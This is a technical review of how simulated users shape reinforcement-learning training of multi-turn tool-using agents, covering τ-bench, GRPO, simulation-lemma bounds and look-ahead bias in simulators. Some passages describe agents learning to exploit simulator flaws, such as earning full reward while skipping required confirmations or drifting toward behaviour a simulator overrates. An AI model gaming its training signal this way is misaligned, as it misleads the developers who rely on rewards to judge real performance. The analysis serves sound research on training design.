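# User Simulators in the Training of Multi-Turn LLM Agents: Fidelity, Feedback and Recovery from Mistakes

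## How an agent is trained against a simulated user

A conversational agent is a language model that works through a task with a person over several turns. It can usually use tools between messages, for example to look up an order, search for flights or change a booking. Developers increasingly train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and shifts towards whatever earned more reward. The agent needs a user to talk to in each attempt, and this is usually a *user simulator*, a model or program that writes the user's turns in place of a person. Recorded conversations don't work because they contain no answers to questions that the recorded agent never asked, and paying people to have thousands of practice conversations with a half-trained model costs too much.

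How well this training works depends on the simulator's *fidelity*, which is how closely its turns, including its reactions to the agent, match those of real users in the same situation. Fidelity matters a great deal after the agent makes a mistake, because the simulator's next turn determines whether the mistake has any consequence in the conversation and whether the agent gets a chance to correct it.

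### Kinds of simulator

Dialogue researchers simulated users long before large language models (LLMs) existed. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) describes a rule-based simulated user for a spoken system that recommended bars, hotels and restaurants. The simulated user has a goal (a central bar that serves beer, plus its name, address and phone number) and an agenda, which is a stack of things still to say. Each system turn pushes new items onto the stack. In the sample dialogue, the user asks for a beer bar and the system proposes a wine bar. Because this conflicts with the goal, a denial goes on top of the stack, and the user next says "No, beer please!" The designers' rules therefore made the user respond to the mistake with an immediate, precise correction. After the system had trained on simulated dialogues,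 40 people tested it and completed 145 of 160 dialogues.

A companion paper, *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda*, named training on real human-computer dialogues as the next step, but rule-based simulators stayed in use for a long time. In *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access*, Dhingra, Li and colleagues (2016) still trained their film-finding agents against a simulator with a simple agenda. One agent succeeded in 80% of conversations with the simulator and 74% with people. A fully neural version did best with the simulator but poorly with people, who often used words outside the simulator's small vocabulary.

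Two kinds of LLM-based simulator have since become the norm. A *role-playing simulator* is an instruction-tuned LLM prompted to act as a user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj et al., 2026) describes this as the dominant type, which is understandable because it needs no human data. In the paper's simplest version, the prompt contains a goal, a statement that the LLM is playing a human user, and advice not to be too detailed. A second version starts with a real person's first message and generates the user's later messages itself. A third also gets a random persona, such as an impatient user who wants short answers.

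A *fine-tuned simulator* is a language model trained on what real users wrote in conversations with assistants. Suh and colleagues trained theirs on WildChat, a large public collection of such conversations, to continue a dialogue from the user's side. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) added users' own reports of why they had sent a message and what they thought of the reply. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the simulator 13 behaviours found in real conversations, including withholding a criterion and shifting the goalposts.

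### τ-bench and τ²-bench

Much of the research on agents with tools uses one family of benchmarks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service for a shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks). An LLM plays the customer from an instruction that the agent never sees. The instruction specifies who the customer is, what they want and which compromise they would prefer, and the designers worded each one so that only one final state of the company's database is correct. The agent has tools for reading and changing that database and a policy document it must follow. The customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. When the customer writes a stop marker, a program compares the database with the correct one and checks that the agent's messages contained any information the task required. The reward is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

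This scoring is fast and objective, but an agent that skips the confirmation required by the policy can still earn a 1. Yao and colleagues also describe a case in which an agent recommended the wrong lamp and the simulated customer approved it without checking its features. They point out that real customers also vary in care and knowledge. That is fair, but it doesn't establish how often a real customer would have approved the lamp.

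*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom help desk where the simulated customer also has tools, in this case a mock phone with airplane mode, mobile data and a status bar. The agent can't operate the phone, so it has to talk the customer through the repair, and a program then checks the result, such as whether the service is connected. Annotators found at least one error by the simulated customer in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail ones and 16% of telecom ones. Errors that made the task impossible occurred in 13%, 12% and 6%, respectively. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rate to the phone, because its state limits what the customer can plausibly claim. The annotators judged whether each turn followed the simulator's guidelines and instructions, used tools properly and continued the conversation naturally. They did not compare the simulator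 with real customers in the same situation, so it could pass these checks and still be far more patient than real customers are.

Both benchmarks were built to test agents and are now also used to train them. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, with the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4-Flash playing the customer. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used τ²-bench's retail tasks, with gpt-oss-120b as the customer.

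### One training step

In a task like those in τ-bench, a customer has a ticket for 12 June and wants to fly on the morning of 14 June instead, at no extra cost. The simulator's prompt contains all these details. The agent starts with its tools, the airline's policy and the customer's first message, which may be only a request to change a flight.

From there the two models alternate. In the notation of Phan and colleagues, with H for the conversation so far and c for the task,

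agent's turn: y_t ~ π(· | H_t)

user's next turn: x_{t+1} ~ u(· | c, H_t, y_t)

π is the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing the next turn given the conversation so far, and u is the simulator. The sign ~ means that each turn is drawn at random, so the same task can lead to different conversations. Between two user turns, the agent may make several tool calls, and their results are added to its history. The conversation ends when the simulator emits an end marker or the turn limit is reached. Suh and colleagues allowed five turns each for the user and the agent, enough for 91% of the conversations in WildChat. A complete simulated conversation is called a *rollout* and receives a reward R.

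A single reward carries little information, because an easy task yields high rewards whatever the agent does. The common remedy is GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, which first appeared in a paper on a mathematics model called DeepSeekMath, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The older method it adapts trains an extra network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains, and compares several attempts at the same task with one another. Each rollout gets an *advantage*,

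A = (R − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

where the mean and standard deviation run over the rewards of the group and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the agent attempts the flight change eight times and succeeds in six. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. The update makes the agent's words and tool calls more probable where the advantage is positive and less probable where it is negative, with a cap on how far one update can go. If all eight rollouts succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the agent nothing.

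Plain GRPO with one reward per conversation gives every turn of a rollout the same advantage. Bao and colleagues give the example of a rollout in which a turn that asks the customer for a missing date gets the same credit as a turn that repeats a failed search. Zhao and colleagues point out that training therefore makes an error and its later repair both more likely or both less likely.

The update changes only the agent. Training code masks the customer's words and the raw tool results so that the agent does not learn to produce them. In the set-ups here, the simulator is *frozen*, meaning its weights stay fixed while the agent trains, so the next batch pairs the updated agent with the same simulator.

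### The user as the transition function

In reinforcement learning, the transition function determines the next situation from the current one and the agent's action. The rules do this in a board game, while in a conversation, as Suh and colleagues stress, the user does it. When a simulator replaces the user, it takes over this role. Tools contribute too, but in τ-bench the same tool call on the same database always has the same result, so the variation comes from the simulated customer.

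Leaving tool results aside, the probability of a whole conversation after the customer's opening message is a product with two factors for each exchange:

P(conversation) = ∏ π(y_t | H_t) · u(x_{t+1} | c, H_t, y_t)

Training changes only the first factor, but the second still influences what the agent learns because it affects how often each history H occurs. A turn that confirms the date makes some replies more likely and others less likely, and each reply leads to different later turns. If the simulator never produces a certain kind of reply, the agent never practises the situation that follows it, and its behaviour there depends on its earlier training.

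Suh and colleagues argue that role-playing simulators make this worse by being predictable. The simulators' transition function is nearly deterministic, whereas people rephrase confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. The choice of customer can also change how hard a task looks. Phan and colleagues found that the same agent succeeded on τ-bench more often when frontier models played the customer than when people did.

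Two rollouts of the same task can also earn different rewards because one simulated customer happened to mention the morning and the other didn't, and GRPO attributes the difference to the agent. This noise should roughly cancel over many rollouts, but a consistent bias in how the simulator reacts will not, because every rollout in every group shares it.

### Writing the turns and supplying the reward

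A simulator always writes the user's turns, and sometimes it also supplies the reward.

Dhingra and colleagues' simulated user both wrote the user's messages and scored each dialogue at the end, based on how high the agent ranked the right film. In τ-bench the simulator only writes, and a database check does the scoring. Open-ended tasks such as editing a text have no database to check, so Suh and colleagues had two separate LLMs grade each finished conversation from 0 to 10 and averaged the grades. These judges could see the user's goal, which was hidden from the agent. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes training an assistant with GRPO, using the average rating across the turns of the conversation as the reward.

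Zhao and colleagues combine an outcome reward from the database with feedback from the simulator. With each visible message, the simulator also produces a private label for what the customer is doing. Confirming, closing the conversation or supplying a detail the agent asked for counts as +1; asking for clarification, challenging a solution or changing one's mind counts as −1; vague replies count as 0. These values are compared across the group, then used as extra credit or blame for the agent's actions since the customer's previous message. The weight on this signal stays at or below 0.5, partly to limit the damage from a biased simulator.

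The simulator affects the reward even when it does not do the scoring. τ-bench uses a fixed program to check the final state of the database, but that state depends on whether the simulated customer noticed a wrong booking and objected. An unrealistic reaction can therefore turn a failure into a success even when the scoring program works correctly.

### A flight change with the wrong date

Return to the customer who wants to fly on 14 June. The agent finds a 9:40 flight, describes it correctly and gets a yes. Then it fills in the tool call with 15 June. Slips of this sort are ordinary: among 36 failures of a GPT-4o agent that Yao and colleagues examined, wrong arguments in tool calls and wrong information to the customer made up 55%. The agent reports that the customer is now on the 9:40 flight on 15 June and asks whether there is anything else. (Had it reported only that the change was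 complete, the customer would have had nothing to object to.)

Here are four ways the customer might reply, with the reward from a τ-bench-style check. Assume that a second change is free and leaves no trace in the database.

| Customer's reply | What happens next | Final booking | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent acceptance: "No, that's everything, thanks." | The conversation ends | 15 June | 0 |
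| Helpful correction: "That's the 15th. I need the 9:40 on the 14th." | The agent repeats the call with the right date | 14 June | 1 |
| Vague complaint: "Hm, that's not what I asked for." | The agent has to work out what is wrong | 14 June if it does | 1 or 0 |
| Angry exit: "Forget it. I'll phone someone." | The conversation ends | 15 June | 0 |

Real customers do all four, so no single reply is unrealistic. Realism depends on how often the simulator gives each one in this situation. *Under-reaction* means letting a mistake pass, or repairing it for the agent, where real users often would not. A simulator that nearly always gives one of the first two replies under-reacts if a fair share of real customers would grumble vaguely or leave. *Over-reaction* means responding to an agent's action more strongly than real users would, for instance by leaving, or by staying angry after the agent has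 fixed the problem. A simulator that leaves over every wrong date over-reacts if most people would point out the error.

A helpful correction from the simulated customer is a difficult case because it looks like good behaviour. The simulator identifies the error and dictates the fix, so the rollout earns full reward even though it includes the agent's earlier wrong booking. If the simulated customer accepts the wrong booking without objecting, the rollout scores 0 because the reward here is based on the database. If the reward were based on the customer's apparent satisfaction, that rollout could score well because the customer politely thanks the agent.

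*Recovery* means bringing a conversation back to a successful end after a mistake or a misunderstanding. It isn't always possible, even with a patient customer. For example, τ-bench's shop allows only one change to a pending order, so the agent can't correct a wrong change. In the flight example recovery is possible, but the four replies give the agent different practice at it. After the helpful correction, the agent needs only one more tool call, with the date the customer has just given. After the vague complaint, it has to reread the conversation, compare the booking with the request or ask a sensible question. Silent acceptance and the angry exit end the rollout before the agent can try to recover.

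## What an unpunished or over-punished mistake does to the learning signal

Comparing the average reward of two behaviours shows how an unrealistic reaction from the simulated user changes what the agent learns. The probabilities in the example below are invented.

### Guessing or asking

A customer wants to change a flight but hasn't made the new date clear. The agent can guess the date and book, or it can ask. A guess is wrong 30% of the time. After a wrong booking, the customer objects with probability q, and the agent then repairs the error with probability r. The reward is 1 if the final booking is right and 0 otherwise, so the expected rewards are

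guess = 0.7 + 0.3 · q · r

ask = 0.98 − l

where l is the share of conversations lost because the customer leaves when asked. The missing 2% stands for failures with other causes.

| User | q · r | l | Guess | Ask | What the agent learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (q = 0.5, r = 0.6) | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.93 | To ask |
| Lenient simulator (q = r = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 | To guess |
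| Over-reactive simulator | 0 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.58 | To guess |
| Simulator that allows no repair | 0 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.93 | To ask, with no successful repairs |

With people, an agent that asks for the date scores 0.93, while one that guesses scores 0.79. The lenient simulator objects to every wrong date and supplies the right one, so a wrong guess doesn't lower the score, while asking still fails 2% of the time. Training with this simulator therefore favors guessing, which scores 1.00 there.

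The over-reactive simulator also teaches the agent to guess instead of asking, but for a different reason. It punishes wrong bookings as hard as possible, since none of them is ever repaired, but it also ends the conversation in response to 40% of the agent's questions, so the agent loses less by guessing.

A general condition makes both cases easier to see. If a guess is wrong with probability e, guessing earns more whenever

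e · (1 − q · r) < 0.02 + l

The left side is the share of guesses that end in an unrepaired error, and the right side is the reward lost by asking. The left side shrinks when the simulator fixes the agent's mistakes, and the right side grows when the simulator reacts badly to questions. Harsh treatment of mistakes encourages asking, but in the third row it raises the left side only to 0.30, which is still below the 0.42 lost by asking.

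With the same people, asking has no advantage for an agent that guesses wrong only 10% of the time, because it would lose 0.07 whether it asked or guessed. Training with a lenient simulator that never leaves when asked favors guessing only if more than 93% of wrong bookings still end well. That threshold drops to 77% if the simulator leaves as often as people do.

The size of the difference matters as well as its sign. If the agent guesses with probability g, its average reward is g · guess + (1 − g) · ask, which changes at the rate guess − ask as g rises. That rate is −0.14 with people, +0.02 with the lenient simulator and +0.12 with the over-reactive one. The lenient simulator's main effect is therefore to remove the pressure against guessing that people exert. It also encourages guessing, but only as much as a small bonus for short conversations would.

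### Groups in which every attempt succeeds

With GRPO, the agent learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all receive the same reward, even if some of them contain mistakes. Suppose the agent tries the flight change eight times and books the wrong date in three of them. The lenient simulator corrects all three. Unless another part of the reward penalises the wrong bookings, all eight rollouts receive the same reward and have an advantage of zero, so training does not discourage the mistake.

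If a simulator reacts to the same eight attempts as the people in the example do, about one of the three wrong bookings ends well and two fail. Six of the eight attempts again succeed, with advantages of +0.58 for the successes and −1.73 for the failures. The repaired rollout still has a positive advantage despite its wrong booking, but the three rollouts with wrong bookings average −0.96, against +0.58 for the clean ones, so the agent books the wrong date less often after the update.

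Larger groups help only if some mistakes still lead to failure. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 32 rollouts per task. With the people in the example, an agent that always guesses would succeed in every rollout of a group of eight about 15% of the time, and in every rollout of a group of 32 about 0.05% of the time. With the lenient simulator, it would succeed in every rollout whatever the group size. Even if a simulator left one wrong booking in a hundred uncorrected, 91% of groups of 32 would contain no failures.

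With the lenient simulator, in a group of eight rollouts where half ask and half guess, only the ones that ask can fail. Most such groups contain no failures and so give no learning signal. In the few that contain one failure, the failed rollout gets an advantage of about −2.65, which causes the small push towards guessing.

Exact ties are less common with graded rewards, such as the 0-to-10 judge scores in the experiments of Suh and colleagues. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so when they lie close together, a slight difference in tone can produce a full-sized advantage. The agent then learns from whatever separated the scores, which may be unrelated to the wrong date.

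### Repairs the agent never practises

In the fourth row of the table, the agent correctly learns to ask, and by a wider margin than people would justify (0.23 instead of 0.14). But it may still make a mistake for some other reason, such as misreading the customer's answer. Half of the people in the example would then object and give it a chance to correct the mistake, which training has never rewarded it for doing.

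The gradient that drives the update shows why. Leaving out GRPO's cap on the size of each step, it has the form

∇J = E[ Σ_t A · ∇ log π(y_t | H_t) ]

where J is the expected reward, A the advantage and the average E runs over the rollouts. Each term belongs to a conversation history H_t that actually occurred, so with a simulator that never objects, no term concerns how to answer an objection. The agent's behaviour there may still change, because the same weights produce all its replies, but no reward steers that change.

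The product q · r can be zero in two ways. If q = 0, the simulated customer never objects, so the agent never gets a chance to repair its mistake. If r = 0 because the customer stays angry whatever the agent does, the agent gets that chance, but a sensible question and a useless apology both end in failure. In a group that also contains successes, both get a negative advantage. Training could therefore make the agent less willing to attempt a repair, at least when credit is assigned to whole conversations. Methods that assign credit turn by turn can reduce this effect, but they can't reward a repair that the simulator never accepts.

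Wang and colleagues describe a similar gap in agents trained on recorded conversations. In their example, a maths tutor makes a small logical error early on. A real student would express confusion or point out the mistake, and the conversation would no longer resemble the expert-guided recordings. The tutor has never seen such a conversation and may make further errors. Wang and colleagues expect live practice with a simulated user to teach recovery because it exposes the agent to its own mistakes. That is reasonable, but the simulated user has to leave some of the repair to the agent, which the lenient simulator never does.

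Rare success has much the same effect as no visit at all. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) illustrates this with a "combination lock". The learner must choose the correct one of two actions at each step, one wrong choice ends the attempt, and the only reward comes after the last step. With ten steps, random choices open the lock about once in 1,024 attempts, and until then the learner cannot tell which choices were right.

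Recovery after a vague complaint has some of this structure. The agent must realise that the complaint concerns the booking, compare the booking with the request, find or ask for the right date, and book again. If it took each step with a probability of 0.2, it would complete all four in 0.16% of attempts, and 95% of groups of 32 attempts would contain no success. Pretrained language models start with far better odds because they have seen many complaints and corrections. The lock is an extreme case, but it shows why adding difficult users to the training mix may not be enough if the agent almost never succeeds with them.

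### How far simulated success can be from real success

The example compares two behaviours after a single kind of mistake. A more general result bounds the gap between an agent's success with a simulator and its success with people over a whole conversation.

It needs a measure of how different two users are. Take one situation, meaning the task, the conversation so far and the agent's latest turn. Let p(x) be the probability that a real person replies with x, and u(x) the probability that the simulator does. The *total variation* distance between them is

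TV(p, u) = ½ Σ_x |p(x) − u(x)|

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no reply in common. Suppose that, after a wrong booking, 40% of people accept it silently, 25% name the error precisely, 25% complain vaguely and 10% leave. The lenient simulator always names the error precisely. The distance is then ½ (0.40 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 0.10) = 0.75. (These percentages fit the table if the agent always repairs the booking after a precise correction and one time in five after a vague complaint.)

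Suppose a conversation has at most T user turns after the opening message and ends with a reward between 0 and 1. For each k from 0 to T, there is a mixed conversation in which the simulator writes the first k user turns and real people write the rest. The conversation is real when k = 0 and fully simulated when k = T.

Raising k by one changes who writes a single turn. The turns before it come from the simulator in both versions and the turns after it come from people in both. Let V(x) be the expected final reward once the user has replied with x. Swapping the author of that one turn changes the expected reward by

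Σ_x (p(x) − u(x)) · V(x)

Because V(x) lies between 0 and 1, this can't be larger than TV(p, u). The extreme case is one in which every reply that people give more often than the simulator leads to certain success and every other reply to certain failure, or the reverse. Going from k = 0 to k = T takes T swaps, so

|J_people(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ Σ_t E[TV_t] ≤ T · ε

Here J_people(π) and J_sim(π) are the agent's expected rewards with people and with the simulator. The average E is over the situations the agent reaches at turn t, and ε is the largest distance in any of those situations. (This ε is not the tiny constant in the GRPO formula.) The agent, the tools and the scoring must be the same in both cases.

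In the example, an agent that always guesses produces a wrong booking in 30% of conversations. If the lenient simulator is accurate everywhere else, the middle expression is 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225. The actual gap is 1.00 − 0.79 = 0.21, so the bound is close.

This kind of result is called the *simulation lemma*. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to Kearns and Singh's 2002 work on efficiently exploring an unknown environment. The original version covers tasks that give rewards at every step and discount later ones. The monograph with the combination lock has a version for a total reward between 0 and 1, which uses the same sum of per-step distances. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) also averages the distance over the situations that the policy visits inside the simulator.

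The version by Wang and colleagues is specifically about dialogue, and they conclude that simulator errors compound quadratically with the number of turns. Their bound is

|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ R_max · Σ_i (H − i) · δ_i

with i running from 0 to H − 1. H is the number of turns, R_max the largest reward per turn, and δ_i the average distance at turn i. The factor H − i appears because an early deviation can spoil every later reward. If there is only one reward, at the end, the quadratic growth disappears. That was the case in their own experiments, which allowed up to seven rounds. Their δ is also twice the total variation. With seven rounds and the same ε in each, their formula allows a gap of 56ε, while the bound for a single final reward allows 7ε.

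Even the bound T · ε is too pessimistic for long conversations, because it counts a conversation that has already diverged as if it could diverge again. Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking the overlap between the real and simulated distributions. If each turn keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap, the total difference in a reward that ranges from 0 to 1 is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T. For ε = 0.05, this gives 0.23 instead of 0.25 after five turns. After 20 turns it gives 0.64, while T · ε gives 1, the largest difference possible.

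### The simulator's error depends on the agent

The bound uses the simulator's error in the situations that the current policy produces, so a frozen simulator can become less accurate as training changes those situations.

Suppose an agent starts out asking a question in 90% of conversations and guessing in 10%. The lenient simulator's error is 0.05 per conversation when the agent asks, because 5% of people would leave after the question and the simulator never does. When the agent guesses, the error is 0.225. The average is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.225, or about 0.07, so someone who checked the simulator before training would have found it fairly accurate. Once the agent has learned to guess every time, the average is 0.225, more than three times as high.

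This isn't a coincidence, since the agent moved to guessing precisely because the simulator overrates it. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, make the general argument. A simulator can predict 99% of transitions correctly and still fail on one that the agent learns to visit again and again. They would therefore judge a simulator by its worst case,

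min over simulators, max over policies: |V_π(real) − V_π(simulated)|

where V_π is the expected reward of policy π. They also prove that the search for the most damaging policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the reward is the simulator's one-step error as estimated by a separate critic. In their experiments, training simulators in this way reduced prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Those were continuous control tasks, which are a long way from conversations with customers.

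Dann and colleagues say that a powerful optimiser will inevitably find such flaws. Whether an LLM agent finds them depends on how long it trains and what it tries. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained for only 10 updates on maths and 20 on document editing. An agent also can't discover that the simulator overrates a behaviour if it never tries that behaviour. Experiments are needed to show whether agents exploit their simulators in practice.

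A fine-tuned simulator has an additional problem, because its training data came from conversations with some other assistant. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second form of the simulation lemma for learned simulators, which adds a term for the difference between the policy under test and the policy that collected the data. If the recorded assistant nearly always asked for the date, the recordings contain few reactions to a wrong guess. The simulator can then reproduce those conversations very well and still have little basis for its reaction to an agent that guesses. (Labels taken from finished conversations can introduce a separate bias.)

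### Limits of the bound

T · ε limits the error for one agent. Training also means choosing between possible agents, so the simulator must be right about the behaviour the agent gives up as well. Lobel and Parr show that an agent that is optimal in the simulator falls short of the best agent in the real environment by at most the sum of the simulator's errors about the two agents.

The over-reactive simulator shows why the second error matters. Asking scores only 0.58 with the simulator but 0.93 with people. Guessing scores 0.70 with the simulator and 0.79 with people, so the agent trained with the simulator learns to always guess. Testing a simulator only with the agent it trained can miss this kind of error. Here, the test would suggest only that the simulator was a bit strict, because the trained agent no longer asks.

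With people, asking beats guessing by 0.14. If we know only that the simulator's error is at most T · ε for each behaviour, the two errors together must stay below 0.14 to guarantee the right choice. With five user turns, ε must be below 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points in every situation. A much less accurate simulator could still teach the agent to ask, because the errors may cancel or affect both options equally, but the bound doesn't guarantee this.

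Low error in training does not guarantee that the agent practices recovery either. The simulator in the fourth row has no error for an agent that always asks, because it gives asking a value of 0.93, the same as people do, but it is completely wrong about what happens after a mistake. If the agent makes a mistake in 2% of conversations, that flaw can change its average reward by at most 0.02. A deployed agent that meets noisier requests and makes more mistakes would lose more, and low error in training does not indicate how well it would cope.

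A distance over exact wording would treat "That's the 15th, I need the 14th" and "wrong day, should be the 14th" as unrelated replies, even if the agent handled them identically. Dann and colleagues make a similar point with a television that shows static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static is perfect for choosing actions, even though it copies the environment poorly. For conversations, it makes more sense to group replies by what they lead to, as with the four reactions to a wrong booking. But if an agent understands one phrasing of a complaint and misses another, grouping the two together hides a difference that affects the reward.

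Estimating ε would require many human replies to the same agent behaviour in the same situation. The theorem of Wang and colleagues refers to the distance from real users, but they trained their calibrated simulator on turns written by Qwen3-235B, a larger LLM, so their experiments can't give a value for ε.

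## Simulators that inherit the habits of the agent in their training data

A simulator trained on real conversations also learns from the behavior of the agent in them. If that agent was often unhelpful, many of the recorded users were annoyed, and it is easy to mistake their annoyance for a trait they had before the conversation. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) show that a common way of training simulators leads to this mistake, even with a perfect language model.

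### Labels from finished conversations

Developers often want to test an agent with a particular kind of user, such as a frustrated customer whom the agent has to calm down. To simulate one, they usually start with logs of people talking to a deployed agent. An LLM annotator reads each finished conversation and labels it with anything from a few words ("ends up frustrated") to a whole description of the user. Developers then fine-tune a simulator to produce the user's turns one at a time, with the label in its prompt from the start. To test a new agent, they prompt the simulator with the label they want.

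*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method as the typical pipeline. One model writes a description of the user from the finished conversation, and another plays the user from that description. After training, the paper's description writer more reliably included constraints that the user had introduced in later turns. That helps reproduce the old conversation, but it also puts later events in the simulated user's prompt before the agent has replied to anything. Descriptions also worked better when they came from the conversation being reproduced than from another conversation with the same user. Leaked information may explain part of that gap, although people also behave differently from one task to the next.

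Suppose the logs contain many frustrated users because the old agent gave useless answers. During fine-tuning, the label "ends up frustrated" appears with angry turns, whether the user's temper or the agent's answers caused the anger. If the label stays the same, the simulated user gets angry even when a new agent answers perfectly. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this *look-ahead bias* because information from the end of a conversation shapes earlier turns.

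With this label, frustration emerged in 75 to 78% of the simulated conversations with each of four shopping assistants, compared with 8 to 13% for people. A high rate is expected because the label specified frustration, but the rate hardly depended on the assistant. The assistant that frustrated the fewest people (8.1%) had the highest simulated rate (78.0%), though the differences between the simulated rates are within the margin of error. A simulator that becomes frustrated about 77% of the time with every assistant can't test whether an agent can calm people down.

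### How large the bias is

Theorem 1 in the paper compares how often a whole conversation τ occurs with the simulator and with people when the agent is the same. In the notation used so far, it says

P_sim(τ) / P_people(τ) = E_z [ ∏_t P_old(z | H_t) / P_old(z | H_t, y_t) ]

Here z is the label, H_t is the conversation up to the user's latest turn, and y_t is the agent's reply. P_old denotes probabilities in the old agent's logs, and E_z averages over the labels the annotator might give τ. The theorem assumes that the simulator has learned the logs perfectly and that labels occur as often as they did in the logs.

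Each factor is the probability of the label just before the agent's reply divided by its probability just after. If the reply makes no difference to the label, the factor is 1. If a good reply makes the label "satisfied" more likely, the factor is below 1, so the simulation contains too few conversations in which a good reply leads to satisfaction. If a bad reply makes "satisfied" less likely, the factor is above 1, so the simulation contains too many conversations in which the user is satisfied despite a bad reply. The new agent's policy doesn't appear on the right-hand side. It affects which conversations occur, but the distortion of each one comes from the old logs.

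The proof uses Bayes' rule. Conditioning on a label multiplies the probability of each user turn by the factor by which that turn changes the label's probability. The agent's replies also change the label's probability, but the new agent picks them without seeing the label, so the simulation doesn't adjust for their effect and the product above remains uncorrected.

Tennenholtz and colleagues illustrate this with a recommender agent. A shopper makes a vague request, and the agent recommends one of two items. Shoppers buy the good item 80% of the time and the poor one 20% of the time. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half of the logged conversations are labeled "purchase". A new agent always recommends the good item, so its true success rate is 0.8. It scores only 0.5 with the simulator, because the label already determines whether the shopper buys. The bias factor for a purchase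 is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625.

An agent that always recommended the poor item would also score 0.5, which is 2.5 times its true rate. The simulator therefore gives the best and worst agents the same score. It also shows both kinds of unrealistic reaction, since half of the simulated shoppers walk away from a good recommendation and half accept a poor one, while only a fifth of people would in each case.

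### Controllability collapse

A tester may want to change the old proportions of the labels, for example by including only successful conversations. The simulated users should then represent people who would succeed with the new agent, and they may differ from the people who succeeded with the old one.

In the paper's example, users are equally likely to open with request A or request B. The old agent succeeds with 100% of A requests and 50% of B requests, so two thirds of its successes begin with A. A stricter new agent succeeds with 50% of A requests and 10% of B requests, so five sixths of its successes begin with A. The simulator still starts with A two thirds of the time, as in its training data.

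One could try to correct this by weighting each simulated conversation. The weight for one user turn x_t is

ρ_t = P_new(x_t | z, conversation so far) / P_sim(x_t | z, conversation so far)

and the weight W for the whole conversation is the product of these ratios. In the example, ρ is 1.25 for A and 0.5 for B, with a variance of 0.125 after a single turn. Theorem 2 concerns what happens over many turns. If the variance of ρ_t is at least η at every turn, then after T turns

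Var(W) ≥ (1 + η)^T − 1

With η = 0.1, the variance is at least 0.77 after six turns and 5.7 after 20. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 weighted conversations are equivalent to at most about 565 unweighted ones after six turns and about 150 after 20. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this *controllability collapse*. Unlike the per-turn error in the T · ε bound, it can happen even when the simulator has learned its training data well.

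They also write that testing a new policy guarantees such a mismatch, but that claim is too strong. If the new agent had halved both success rates, to 0.5 and 0.25, two thirds of its successes would still have begun with A, and the variance at that turn would have been zero. The mismatch arises when success rates change by different proportions for different users. This will often happen when an agent really improves, but η has to be measured.

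### Three remedies

One remedy is to condition only on traits that were fixed before the conversation, such as the user's goal or familiarity with computers. The agent's replies can't change these, so every factor in Theorem 1 equals 1. But these traits are hard to determine. In the paper's experiments, the annotator inferred a "cognitive profile" from the finished conversation, and the profile included whether the user's tone was adversarial or urgent, either of which an unhelpful agent could have caused.

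A simulated user's traits are also fixed only if they are specified. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, found that LLMs infer the rest from the conversation. For example, a model playing a 30-year-old man may become a serious athlete if a health coach uses technical terms, but a less active person if the coach talks more generally. In one experiment, simulated readers with a given age and sex discussed a book with an agent that either praised or criticized it, then answered questions about their race, citizenship, politics and whether they already knew the book. None of this should depend on the agent, but the answers shifted for most models, by widely varying amounts. Specifying more traits, particularly ones relevant to the topic, reduced the drift for many models. In a survey version of the experiment, however, adding general traits such as income and marital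 status at first increased the drift for several models.

The second remedy replaces the label with a state that changes during the conversation. The simulator writes a short note on the user's mood, mental load and current intention before writing each user turn. The annotator who prepares the training data sees only the conversation up to that point, so the notes can't reflect what the agent does later.

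On WildChat, a changing state brought simulated conversations close to the length of real ones. Real users wrote 4.31 turns on average, compared with 7.37 for a simulator given labels summarising the whole scenario and 4.78 for the one with a changing state. The changing state had less effect on what the simulated users wrote. Users made highly detailed requests in 11.5% of real conversations, 24.5% of those with the label-conditioned simulator and 21.1% of those with the changing state. They refined their request step by step in 48.4% of real conversations, but in only about 30% with either simulator. The rate was 32.3% for a simulator with no label, so look-ahead bias can't be the main reason simulated users refine their requests less often.

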